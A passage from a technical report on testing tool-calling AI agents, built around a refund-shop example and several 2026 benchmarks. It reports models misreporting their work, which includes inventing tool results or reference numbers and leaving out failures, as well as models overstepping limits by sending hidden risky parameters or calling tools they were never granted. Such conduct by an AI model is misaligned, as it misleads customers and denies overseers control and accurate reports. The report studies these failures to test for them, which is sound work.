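The original definition of `issue_refund` doesn't forbid undeclared fields, so a validator would accept the invented `currency` field. The tester has to try it to find out whether the payment service ignores the field or acts on it.

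Xiong and colleagues also devised 15 ways to disturb an agent's inputs, such as removing or swapping parameter descriptions, replacing a value in the user's request with an indirect description, and renaming the fields in a tool's result. They found that invented names came mainly from the model, and the other errors mainly from the inputs. The models they used, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are too old for the rates to matter now, but the changes are easy to copy. The shop could have a customer write "the parcel from last Tuesday" instead of "A1043", or add the prefix "ID_" to the order number a tool returns, and see whether either model starts to refund the wrong order.

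An answer key catches all five types of error in a test, but a live system has no answer key. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, uses a language model to check each value after the ordinary type check. The model compares the value with the parameter's description and with common sense, and accepts it if in doubt. It might flag a refund of 42 cents if it were given the order's total, or if the description mentioned cents. But the call and the original schema alone don't show that the value should be 4250 rather than 42.

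### Direct instructions and inferred parameters

So far the correct parameter values have mostly been in the conversation. But often the user states a goal and the model has to work out the values from it. *Design and performance of AI agents interfacing with an atomic layer deposition tool* (Yanguas-Gil, Jones, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations with nine models, using one agent and one interface to a real reactor.

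Atomic layer deposition grows a thin film by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. The reactor has several channels, each connected to a different chemical, and the prompt told the model what each one held. The model had to reply in JSON with the channels to use and the number of cycles. In an instruction task, the user named the chemicals, for example "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water". In a process task, the user named only the product, for example "Grow ten cycles of alumina", and the model had to know which chemicals make it. There were 30 process tasks, each with five independent runs. A review by the lead author, Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, gives these average scores, where 1 is perfect:

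| Model | Instruction | Process |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| o3 | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A tester who used only direct instructions would have found GPT-4o and o3 equally good, but on the process tasks GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of the points and o3 lost almost none. The models' ranking also differed between the two kinds of task, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than GPT-4o on direct instructions and better on processes.

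Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, on both instructions and processes. The difference on instructions is no larger than the variation listed for Sonnet 4.5 (0.05). The difference on processes is 0.07, well above the variation of 0.02 listed for each model, so it is probably real for this agent and these tasks. All nine models are now at least a generation old, and Yanguas-Gil notes that the results are specific to the agent and interface. The results are still a reason to test an upgrade from the same company as carefully as a switch to a different one.

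The models tended to fail on processes that are rare in the scientific literature and on counterintuitive ones, such as growing a pure metal with a chemical that normally oxidises. For the shop, an instruction task would be "refund €42.50 for A1043", and a process task would be "refund whatever our policy allows for a parcel that arrived ten days late". The shop needs both kinds, and the process tasks should cover unusual rules that a model can't guess from what other shops do.

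### Tools and parameters that don't exist

Models sometimes call a tool that isn't on the list. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 model configurations on 108 tasks in realistic software, with 604 tools in total, and counted invented tool names separately from errors that occurred while a tool ran. The leading models, which then included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, invented few names. Every model caused errors while running tools, but models with more of these errors did not reliably have lower overall success rates, perhaps because an error message can help a model correct itself. The shop should also count invented names and running errors separately, and should not treat the total number of errors as a measure of quality.

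Invented parameters can be more dangerous, because the server may accept them. Alam, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HALLPERM* with six tools, five of which would accept risky parameters that their schemas didn't mention. For example, the file tool had a hidden `delete` option, and the prompt asked the model to delete some log files. In half the cases, the general instructions told the model to do its best with the tool even if the schema didn't show the necessary capability.

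The models sent a risky hidden parameter in six of 768 cases (0.78%). All six calls came from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sent none. Each model ran 48 cases once, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a rate of a few per cent, and newer Claude models do sometimes invent fields. The test also counted only parameters that the server would have accepted, so it doesn't measure how often models invent parameters in general. The shop can set up the same test by giving its mock refund tool an undocumented `force` option that skips the refund limit, then having a customer demand a larger refund than the limit allows.

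The harness determines whether an invented call does any harm. In *The Unauthorized Tool Call Problem*, Piotr Czapla of Answer.AI describes a case from early 2026 in which Claude 4.5 called `add_msg`, a function that existed in the user's programming session but that nobody had given the model. The harness looked up the name among all the functions in that session and ran it, and the model reported that it had added the message. Czapla reproduced similar behaviour with Gemini and Grok. In another demonstration, a Claude model that had permission only to list GitHub issues called a different tool, which returned the user's email address.

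In the shop, the same fault could let an agent that is only permitted to look up orders issue a refund, because the payment service is connected to the same harness. Testing the harness directly is a more reliable way to find this fault than testing the model. Models usually refuse to call a tool they don't have, and in Czapla's demonstration, adding one exclamation mark to a message changed the outcome. The direct test doesn't need a model. The tester writes a call to a tool that exists on the server but isn't on the agent's list, passes it to the harness as if a model had produced it, and checks that the harness refuses to run it.

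## Testing whether the model uses and reports what the tool returned

A model can make the right call and still give the customer a wrong answer. After a tool returns, the model has to read the result, decide what to do next and describe what happened, and the customer sees only the description. Suppose the shop has already refunded order A1043 and the customer asks when the money will arrive. The order record says 13 working days. The reply can go wrong in four ways:

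| Failure | Trace | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without a call | no call | "It takes 5 to 7 working days." |
| Ignoring the result | `look_up_order` returns 13 working days | "It takes 5 to 7 working days." |
| Adding invented details | `look_up_order` returns 13 working days | "It takes 13 working days. Your reference is RF-2291." |
| Obeying text it cannot carry out | `look_up_order` returns "Session expired. Run `shop login` in a terminal." | "Please run `shop login`", although the agent has a login tool |

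A model that doesn't call the tool and a model that ignores the tool's result can send the customer the same reply, so the tester needs the trace to tell them apart. The causes probably differ too. A missing call may come from a parser fault or a vague tool description, whereas a model that ignores the result had the right information in its prompt and wrote something else.

### Trap values

In the trap method, the mock tool returns a value that is possible but that the model is unlikely to guess, such as a refund time of 13 working days, and the tester checks which value appears in the reply. If most shops take about a week to refund and the mock tool also returned a week, the model could guess correctly without reading the result.

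A trap can also contradict something the customer has said. If the customer writes that the parcel cost €45 and the order record says €42.50, the agent should refund 4250 cents. The tester should use many different values and give both models the same ones.

The method shows which value the model used, but not where a wrong value came from. The model may have learned it in training, copied it from the conversation or made it up.

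### ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench*, published in July 2026, applies the trap method to 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 tasks the model needs a tool, and the mock tool returns a value that contradicts the one a model would probably remember. For example, a share price might be well above its level in the training data. The other 250 are control tasks, such as explaining a concept, which the model should answer without calling a tool. Each model sees nine tools and may call one. The harness returns the prepared value, then switches tools off while the model writes its answer.

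Every task that needs a tool gets one of four labels, so the four rates add up to 100%. Clean use means the model called the expected tool and used its data. A skip means the model made no valid call. The third label means the model made a call but ignored the result, and the fourth means it made a call but added structured details, such as dates or identifiers, that the tool had not returned. For the control tasks, the benchmark reports how often a model made an unnecessary call and how often it answered correctly without one. A set of fixed rules and two language models each label every trace, and the majority decides.

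These are the results, in per cent, for seven of the 19 models in the main comparison:

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary call | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33 | 11.80 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 97.18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.33 | 19.87 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 98.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28 | 15.64 | 4.41 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00 | 18.57 | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 98.00 |
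| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.84 | 17.45 | 4.30 | 2.42 | 1.20 | 98.39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58 | 24.23 | 11.17 | 2.02 | 77.73 | 8.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32 | 20.64 | 30.43 | 1.61 | 98.39 | 0.00 |

Grok-4.3 had the highest clean-use rate, though its lead over the next model, another version of Grok, was within the margin of error. Even Grok-4.3 failed on about one task in seven, mostly by not calling the tool.

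Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B have almost the same clean-use rate, but they fail differently. Out of 750 tasks, Claude skipped the call in about 117 and ignored the result in about 33, while Qwen skipped the call in about 149 and ignored the result in about 5. Forcing a lookup before every answer might prevent many of Qwen's failures, but it would not help when Claude has the right value and reports another.

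Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differ much more on the control tasks. Qwen answered 98% of these tasks correctly without calling a tool. Llama did so on 9%, because it usually called one anyway.

The judges' instructions count a call to any tool other than the expected one as a skip. This may explain how Llama-3.1-8B could call tools on 98% of the control tasks and still "skip" 21% of the tasks that needed a tool. The shop should record missing calls and calls to the wrong tool separately.

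Fabrication after a call was rare, at 2.42% for the worst model, but the benchmark's label covers only details that a model adds after calling the right tool. A model can also invent the whole result. On the tasks that needed a tool, glm-4-9b made no executed calls, yet several of its answers named a tool as the source and gave plausible values. The benchmark counts these answers as skips and leaves the model out of the main table. This report classes them as fabricated outputs, and they are probably the most misleading kind, because the customer cannot tell that the model looked nothing up. The prompt may have led the model to name a tool, because it required a fixed answer format and its example began by naming the tool.

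Models might ignore tool results more often without the kind of instruction that ToolFailBench gave them. Its finance prompt, for example, told them in capital letters that the tool's value was the truth, even if it surprised them. The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Among the 17 models that rarely made unnecessary calls, the median under the fixed rules was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity, so the shop can't assume that either figure applies to refunds. Newer models have replaced many of those in the table.

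The benchmark's main limit is that each task has a single turn, so it doesn't test whether a model carries a result correctly into the next call, recovers from an error or keeps track of changes it has made.

### Longer tasks

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 longer tasks with 36 real MCP servers. The reference solutions average 9.8 steps. For each task, experts listed the facts that a correct answer should contain, and a language model checked the answer for each fact separately. A partly correct fact earned half a point, and a tested model passed a task if it earned at least 75% of the points. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks.

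A language model then assigned one main cause to each of the roughly 6,900 failures. Problems with tool calls (malformed parameters, wrong tools, missing calls or poor recovery from errors) caused 36.7% of them. Bandi and colleagues call the other 63.3% cognitive failures. Not all of these followed a tool result, since 15.1% of all failures were misunderstandings of the task. Stopping too early caused 18.7% of all failures, combining results wrongly 12.0%, misreading a result 7.6% and inventing facts 4.1%.

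As in ToolFailBench, two models with similar totals can fail in different ways. Multiplying each model's failure rate by the share of each cause gives these percentages of all tasks:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Stopped too early | 0.8% | 9.3% |
| Combined results wrongly | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| Invented facts | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Made no tool call | 1.9% | 0.3% |

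In the shop, a model that stops too early might refund only one of a customer's two lost parcels, while one that combines results wrongly might look up both orders but promise the wrong total. The typical failure can also change with an upgrade. Early stopping made up 36.3% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 but only 3.8% of those of its successor, Opus 4.7, while the share of wrongly combined results rose from 8.7% to 25.0%. Tests written around the older model's typical failures would have missed many of the newer model's failures.

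The labels are less certain than the pass rates. The language model that assigned them compared each failed trace with one reference solution, so it may have mislabeled failures by a model that approached the task very differently.

### Wrong results without an error message

So far the tool's answer has been correct, but in a live system a tool may return another customer's order record and report success. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how models cope with faulty tools in 327 simulated retail tasks with 1,665 tools. It replaced some of the tools a model needed with faulty ones, but always left at least one route to the answer. One kind of faulty tool returned an explicit error, another returned a wrong value without warning, and a third did a related but different job. In the paper's example of a wrong value, a request for a refund's status returns "tuna".

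Silent faults reduced accuracy the most for all four models in this part of the study. No model used the text of an explicit error as an argument in a later call, but after a silent fault, models passed the wrong value to a later tool in 42.2% of cases overall, including 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B. Each later call can then look valid while the agent works with the wrong data.

The four models also ended their failed runs differently. The table gives the most common ending for each, in tests without the added faults:

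| Model | Usual ending of a failed run | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | states that it cannot give the answer | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | gives a wrong value as the answer | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | gives a wrong value as the answer | 81.7% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | keeps searching without an answer | 90.8% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash both solved about 52% of the tasks, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. The benchmark counts giving up as a failure because every task had a solution, which the models were told in the prompt. In the shop, where some requests are impossible, an agent that admits it cannot find an order is much safer than one that refunds an amount taken from the wrong record.

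Silent faults make the trap method harder to interpret, because a model should believe a surprising value in a trap but question one caused by a silent fault. A model that reports every result word for word would pass all the traps but might repeat "tuna" to the customer. The shop therefore needs both tests, and they should be clearly different. A trap value should be unusual but consistent with everything else in the conversation, as 13 working days is. A faulty value should contradict something the model can see. For example, the mock tool could return order A1034 when the model asked for A1043, or a status that isn't in the tool's description. The model should respond to a faulty value by trying again or handing the case to an employee, and it should not refund anything in the meantime.

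A third version tests how the model handles results that are true but incomplete. If `issue_refund` returns "pending" instead of "paid", the reply shouldn't say the money is on its way.

### Instructions the agent cannot carry out

Error messages can mislead a model even when they are accurate. Many MCP servers reuse messages that programmers wrote for other programmers, who can open a terminal or change a setting, but an agent that can only call tools can do neither. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 popular servers. Of the 67 credential errors that suggested a next step, 62 suggested running a terminal command, changing a configuration or visiting a web page.

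To measure the effect, they replayed tasks from an existing benchmark up to a certain call, made that call fail and saved the state. They then continued from the same point with different error texts, so only the text varied. For expired credentials, the agent could always recover by calling a login tool with details from earlier in the conversation and repeating the failed call. One text gave only the cause. Another added a terminal command that the agent had no way to run. The table shows how often each of five OpenAI models completed the task, in per cent, over 24 scenarios with three runs each:

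| Model | Cause only | Terminal command added | Loss in points | Login tool named instead | Command deleted by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 58 | 18 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 57 | 35 | 89 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 46 | 39 | 82 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 6 | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 57 | 26 | 88 | 85 |

Adding one sentence lowered GPT-6 Astra's result from 75% to 6%. It usually stopped and left the repair to the user, for example by asking the user to sign in, even though it had a login tool. GPT-5.5 more often ignored the command and logged in. Xu and Wu connect this with OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as a model that may take written limits too seriously and hand work back early. That explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it, and all five models come from one company. GPT-6 Astra's loss was 51 points larger than GPT-5.5's (95%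 interval 29 to 72), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A shop that upgraded from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra could see its agent start giving up on errors it used to handle, with no change to the server.

The table's last two columns show the remedies. The server's maintainer can replace the command with the name of a tool, as in "Call ticket_login first." An agent developer who can't change the server can have a small model delete suggested steps before the main model reads the message. Average recovery rose from 45% to 84% when the message named the login tool, and to 82% when a small model deleted the suggested steps.

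Neither remedy works everywhere. When a service rejected a call because of a rate limit, the models recovered in only 5% of runs if the message gave just the cause, so a filter that deletes the next step would leave them stuck. With GitHub's wording, "Wait before retrying.", they recovered in 6%. Naming the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. When a permission was missing, the models never recovered from the cause alone, and they recovered in only 53% of runs when the message named the login tool. Some servers don't offer a login tool, so their messages can't name one.

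The shop also needs to adapt the rate-limit result before using it for payments. In the experiment, the rejected call never reached the service, and the repeated call succeeded at once. But if a payment goes through and only its confirmation is lost, repeating the call pays twice. The tool should therefore request a repeat only when the server has confirmed that nothing was paid, and the message should include that fact.

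The shop can copy the replay method by saving a conversation just before a tool call, collecting the real error messages its servers can return, and continuing from the saved point with each message, once in full and once with only the cause. If a model does worse with the full message, the wording is the problem. The wording matters less when the model's own call is wrong. After a malformed argument, a missing field, a wrong tool or a nonexistent identifier, the models recovered about as often from "Operation failed." as from any more detailed text.

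### Obstacles the model leaves out

A model can also mislead the customer by leaving something out. Suppose `issue_refund` succeeds but `send_notice` fails, and the model replies, "We have refunded €40.00." The reply is true, but the customer may wait for an email that the shop never sent.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports this problem in current models. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the same finding from the models' system card, OpenAI's report on their safety tests. OpenAI greatly reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A company that uses these models in its own harness doesn't automatically get those instructions,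 so it needs to run its own test.

A model may also report an error without fixing it. *SecondChance* (2026), a November benchmark of how agents recover from errors, measured how often models did each on simulated customer-service tasks. Without a plan to follow, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, six models told the user in more than 60% of their runs, but they did not necessarily fix the error. For example, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of its runs and corrected it in none. In 26% of its runs, it made further changes to the same account or phone line, such as buying data for it.

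The shop can test for omissions by making one call fail in each run and scoring separately whether the model dealt with the failure and whether its reply mentions what the customer needs to know. It should also include some runs with no failure, to catch a model that apologises for problems that didn't occur.

### Checking an answer against the trace

All these tests require a comparison between what the model wrote and what the tools returned. The tester can do it in five steps.

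1. Collect everything the model told anyone. This includes the final reply and any text it sent through a tool, such as the message in `send_notice`.
2. Match each amount, date and identifier with a tool result, after converting both to the same format and unit (cents or euros).
3. Match each statement about an action with a call that succeeded. "We have refunded you" requires an `issue_refund` call with the status "paid".
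4. Work backwards from the trace. For every failed call and every change the agent made, check that the reply mentions it if the customer needs to know, and doesn't deny it, as models sometimes did in Huyut's simulated bank.
5. Give the statements that remain to a language model acting as a judge, together with the full trace, and have a person check a sample of its decisions.

Code can do most of the work in the second and third steps, but a simple text search makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose the order record says €42.50 and `issue_refund` returned an error. A rule that only looks for "42.50" in the reply would give these results:

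| Reply | Rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "We have refunded €42.50." | passes | false, because the refund failed |
| "I couldn't refund your forty-two euros fifty." | fails | true |
| "I couldn't refund your €42.50." | passes | true |

In ToolFailBench, the fixed rules rejected some faithful answers because the model had not copied the expected text exactly. Average clean use was 71.05% by the rules and 75.02% by the majority of all three labels. The error affected some models more than others, so a strict text match can rank two models by how literally they copy a value. By the rules alone, the small model Qwen3.5-9B beat Claude Haiku 4.5 70.40% to 68.93%, but with the judges included, Claude led 76.47% to 70.03%.

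Judges recognise paraphrases, but they can be too lenient. MCP-Atlas instructs its judge to accept numbers within 5% of the correct one and to require only "reasonable business precision" for financial figures, so a reply that promised €44 for a €42.50 order could pass. The judge also looks only for the expected facts, so it may not penalise an invented reference number beside them. A task passes at 75%, so an answer with three correct facts and one wrong one can also pass. The shop should compare money and order numbers exactly, in code, and use a judge only for the wording.

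Judges also disagree with each other. Three judges in MCP-Atlas gave average pass rates of 65.4%, 63.9% and 62.3% for the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked second, third or fifth depending on the judge. In ToolFailBench, one judge's clean-use rates were about six points lower than the other's. Agreement there was weakest on some of the labels that matter most here. For ignored results, the three labels had a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This kappa is low partly because ignored results are rare, which lowers kappa even when the judges mostly agree.

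A gap of two or three points between models may therefore come from the judge. Before relying on a judge, the tester can take a set of correct replies and plant an error in half of them, such as changing an amount, inventing a reference or leaving out a failure. The tester can then use the share of planted errors the judge catches and the share of correct replies it rejects to see which decisions still need a person.

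## Testing whether the steps happen in the required order

A script can check the order of the calls because the trace records it, whereas judging the wording of a reply may take a second model. The script needs rules, but the shop's procedure is prose written for employees. Suppose it reads: "Verify the customer's identity and look up the order before refunding. Refund each lost order once, then email the customer. If the identity check fails, refund nothing."

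### From a written procedure to rules

Most instructions of this kind fit one of four forms.

| Form | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| A before B | before every refund there is a successful identity check |
| B eventually after A | after every refund there is a notice to the customer |
| exactly one C | each lost order has exactly one successful refund |
| no D on this branch | if the identity check fails, there is no refund |

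Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, offer a formal language for such rules. They derived it from temporal logic, which deals with statements about sequences. If first(A) is the position in the trace of the first call to tool A, then "A before B" means

```
first(A) < first(B)
```

and the statement is false if either call is missing. For an honest customer with a lost parcel, that is what the shop wants. For an impostor, the correct trace contains no refund, so the statement is false and the agent fails the test for doing the right thing. The shop therefore needs a conditional version:

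```
for every call i to issue_refund,
there is a call j to verify_identity with j < i
```

A trace without a refund satisfies this rule automatically. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates such rules from manuals, gives the two versions different names. The conditional version suits prohibitions, and the stricter one suits cases where the customer is owed a refund.

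Both versions check only the tool names. A model that calls `verify_identity`, receives "verified: false" and refunds anyway would satisfy them, so the rule must also require that call j returned "verified: true". If a conversation can involve several accounts, the rule must also check that the verified customer owns the refunded order.

A check for exactly one refund can easily be too strict. If a refund fails without paying and the agent tries again, the trace has two calls but only one payment. A customer with two lost parcels should also get two refunds. The script should therefore count successful refunds for each order. Anand and colleagues had this problem with a manual for treating patients in a video game. Some of their generated rules allowed only one run of a laboratory test, although the manual set no such limit, so they removed those rules by hand. The limit did make sense for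 giving medicine or performing surgery.

Rules can also be too specific. In the same manual, one generated rule accepted only cookies as sugary food for a diabetic patient, because the model that wrote it had not been given the page listing other foods. The shop's rules should require the exact order number and amount, but not exact wording for the notice.

To find such mistakes, MANTRA has a language model write the rules and, separately, a description of which calls the manual permits in each state. A solver then searches for traces on which the two disagree. Of 703 generated test cases, 285 passed this process and a manual review. Many of the others were unresolved rather than wrong, but the number suggests that a first draft of the rules shouldn't be trusted without checking. A tester without a solver can do a smaller version by hand, writing a trace that breaks only one rule, for each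 rule in turn, and asking an employee whether it is a mistake. If it isn't, the rule is too strict.

### Several correct orders

The shop's procedure doesn't specify whether the identity check or the lookup comes first. Either can, as long as the agent reveals nothing from the order record too early, so the four calls have two correct sequences. If a customer has lost two parcels, the agent needs one identity check, two lookups, two refunds and a final notice. Those six calls have 16 correct sequences, and a test that compares the trace with a single reference trace would reject 15 of them.

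Such a test would also score two equally good models differently if only one of them tended to follow the reference sequence. Rules avoid this because they cover only the pairs of calls whose order matters. If the shop later decides that the agent must not open an order before the identity check, it can add one rule without changing the others.

Real traces can contain many different call sequences. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave four open-weight models written business procedures to follow. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, averaged 20 different call sequences per business area and produced 44 for one procedure. Some of the procedures branch, so some variation is expected, and the counts alone don't show how many sequences were wrong.

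### The compliance score

A trace can break one rule and satisfy the rest. Elkoussy and Perez combine the results into a compliance score by giving each rule a weight:

```
score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)
```

Suppose the shop gives "verify before refund" a weight of 3, "look up before refund" 2, "exactly one refund" 3 and "notice after refund" 1, for a total of 9. All the order rules are conditional. For an honest customer with one lost parcel, the scores are:

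| Calls in the trace | Broken rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| verify, look up, refund, notice | none | 1.00 |
| look up, verify, refund, notice | none | 1.00 |
| verify, look up, refund | notice after refund | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 |
| verify, refund, notice | look up before refund | 1 − 2/9 = 0.78 |
| look up, refund, verify, notice | verify before refund | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 |
| verify, look up, refund, refund, notice | exactly one refund | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 |
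| verify, look up | exactly one refund | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 |

The last three traces have the same score. In one, the agent pays before identifying the person asking; in another, it pays twice; and in the last, it pays nothing, an error the shop can correct the next day.

Averaging over many runs makes the problem worse. Suppose model A refunds before verification in one run out of 100 and is otherwise perfect, for an average of 0.997. Model B never refunds before verification, but it omits the notice in ten runs out of 100, and its average is 0.989. The average ranks A above B, although A could pay an impostor. Giving early refunds more weight only changes the error rates at which this happens.

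Some rules must therefore be absolute, so that a run that breaks one fails whatever its score. For the shop, these are "no refund without an earlier successful identity check" and "no second refund for the same order". The "at most one" part of "exactly one refund" thus becomes absolute, while the "at least one" part stays in the score with the lookup and the notice. The score is then useful for ranking models that never break an absolute rule.

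The tester chooses the weights, and Elkoussy and Perez note that this choice strongly affects the score. The shop should fix the weights before it sees any results, so that it can't pick ones that favour the model it already likes.

### Order was the weakest point in AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez used the score to test seven open-weight models on 12 kinds of procedure, such as loops, branches and processing every item in a list. The tasks required from 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools had names like `tool_a` and did simple arithmetic, so a model couldn't fall back on knowledge of the subject. Each model made 360 runs without any help from the harness. These are the shares of rules each model satisfied, in per cent, with the share of correct final answers in the last column:

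| Model | Branch | Arguments from the prompt | Global order | Pair order | Number of calls | Exact arguments | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.8 | 100.0 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.2 | 99.2 | 68.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 | 94.4 | 43.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 45.0 | 60.3 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 99.0 | 29.2 | 48.9 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 50.8 |
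| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6 | 98.1 | 15.3 | 31.2 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.9 | 93.9 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2 | 74.1 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 86.4 | 68.1 | 55.6 |

Global order was the weakest category for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94.4% of its runs but passed only 15.3% of the global order checks. Qwen3-Next-80B did best on order of the seven models but got fewer than half the answers right. Ranking these two models by answers alone would therefore give the opposite result from ranking them by order alone.

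Elkoussy and Perez count a global order check as passed only if the trace contains the whole sequence of one reference solution in order, though extra calls may come in between. A single swap in a sequence of 50 calls fails the check, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 15.3% doesn't mean that it put most of its calls in the wrong place. The model passed 95% of the checks on the number of calls, so it usually made the right calls but in a different order from the reference.

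Some of those arrangements may have been harmless. If a task asks for one call on each item of a list and then a sum, the sum is the same whichever item comes first. The arithmetic tools also have no side effects, so calling them in the wrong order often does no harm, which helps explain how the model could get the answers right. Issuing a refund before an identity check is different, because the shop has already sent the money by the time the check runs.

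### Evidence before the answer

A model can also answer too early. If it names the file that contains a function before it has opened any file, the answer may be right, but it came from memory or a guess. Elkoussy and Perez wrote a grounding rule for this, which requires every file, function and identifier in the final answer to have appeared in an earlier tool result.

They tested it on 160 questions about where 16 public software projects define particular functions and classes. The three models tested could list folders and open files. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave correct answers that broke the grounding rule in 49.7% of its runs, and Gemma-4-31B did so in 48.8%. Neither model gave any correct answers that followed the rule. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gave correct answers that followed it in 3.4% of its runs.

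These figures probably overstate how often the models relied on memory, because the rule is strict. A file path counts as supported only if the model opened the file, so a path that it only saw in a folder listing breaks the rule. Even a long answer fails if one name in it is unsupported. In one run, an answer failed although 53 of its 76 names had support.

The rule is too lenient in other cases. A refusal passes because it names no file. With a stricter prompt that allowed answers only from files the models had opened, the share of Qwen3.5-397B's answers that counted as grounded rose slightly, but 91.7% of those were refusals. An answer also passes if the model opened the wrong file and named it. In the shop, the same rule would catch an agent that promises a refund date it never looked up, but not one that reads the date from another customer's order.

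### A banking study with almost no order violations

In Huyut's simulated bank, by contrast, models rarely broke the required order. The bank's manual explicitly required an identity check before any account information, a suitability check before a complex investment, and screening before a transfer. In the cases where these rules applied, the four models broke none of them in the pipeline, the tool loop or the long-history harness, with 144 episodes in each. When the models had to search for the rules, they broke five in 144 episodes. The pipeline result is little evidence about the models because the pipeline ran the checks itself, but in the other harnesses the models had to make the calls in the right order.

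The choice of models can't explain the gap, because both studies tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, and these two models passed only 11.9% and 29.2% of the global order checks in AgentLTL.

Length may contribute, but there is evidence that it is not the main cause. The compliance score typically changed by less than five points between the easiest and the hardest tasks, though it combines all the categories, so a score for order alone could have changed more. Length could matter because AgentLTL's longest tasks needed 50 calls in sequence, while a bank case took at most twenty steps and its order rules concerned two calls. Even a model that places each call correctly 99% of the time would get a whole sequence of 50 right only about 61% of the time.

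The synthetic tools' generic names may also affect the results. A model could infer from the name `verify_identity` that the call belongs near the start, but it could not infer this from `tool_b`. The study contains a small hint of this effect. Before Elkoussy and Perez trained the 4-billion-parameter model, it answered 4.8% of 83 tasks correctly with the generic names and 23.1% of 39 tasks with names such as `verify_checksum`. The two sets contained different mixes of tasks, so the names may not explain the difference.

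The bank also stated its rules more directly. One sentence in its manual forbids any action before the customer's details match. In AgentLTL, the order follows from a procedure with loops and conditions, and the model has to use the last result to work out which call comes next. The five violations in the search harness fit this explanation, since a model can't follow a rule it hasn't found, but five are too few to settle it (p = 0.06).

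An explicit order isn't always enough. In *FIREBENCH*, Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) had models act as support agents who must collect 10 to 15 pieces of information from a customer in a fixed order, one question per turn. Over 200 trials, the best of 11 models, GPT-4.1, succeeded in 76.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 59.5%, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning in 53.5% and gpt-oss-120b in 47.8%. The order was explicit and the fields had ordinary names, so these results again suggest that length is the problem. The scores don't measure order alone, because a trial also failed if the model changed an answer while recording it, and each model played its own customer. The test also used questions rather than tool calls, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

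Parallel calls may explain more of the gap than the factors above. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that many of the order violations arose when models sent several calls at once instead of waiting for each result. That could not happen in the bank's tool loop, because the harness accepted only one call per step.

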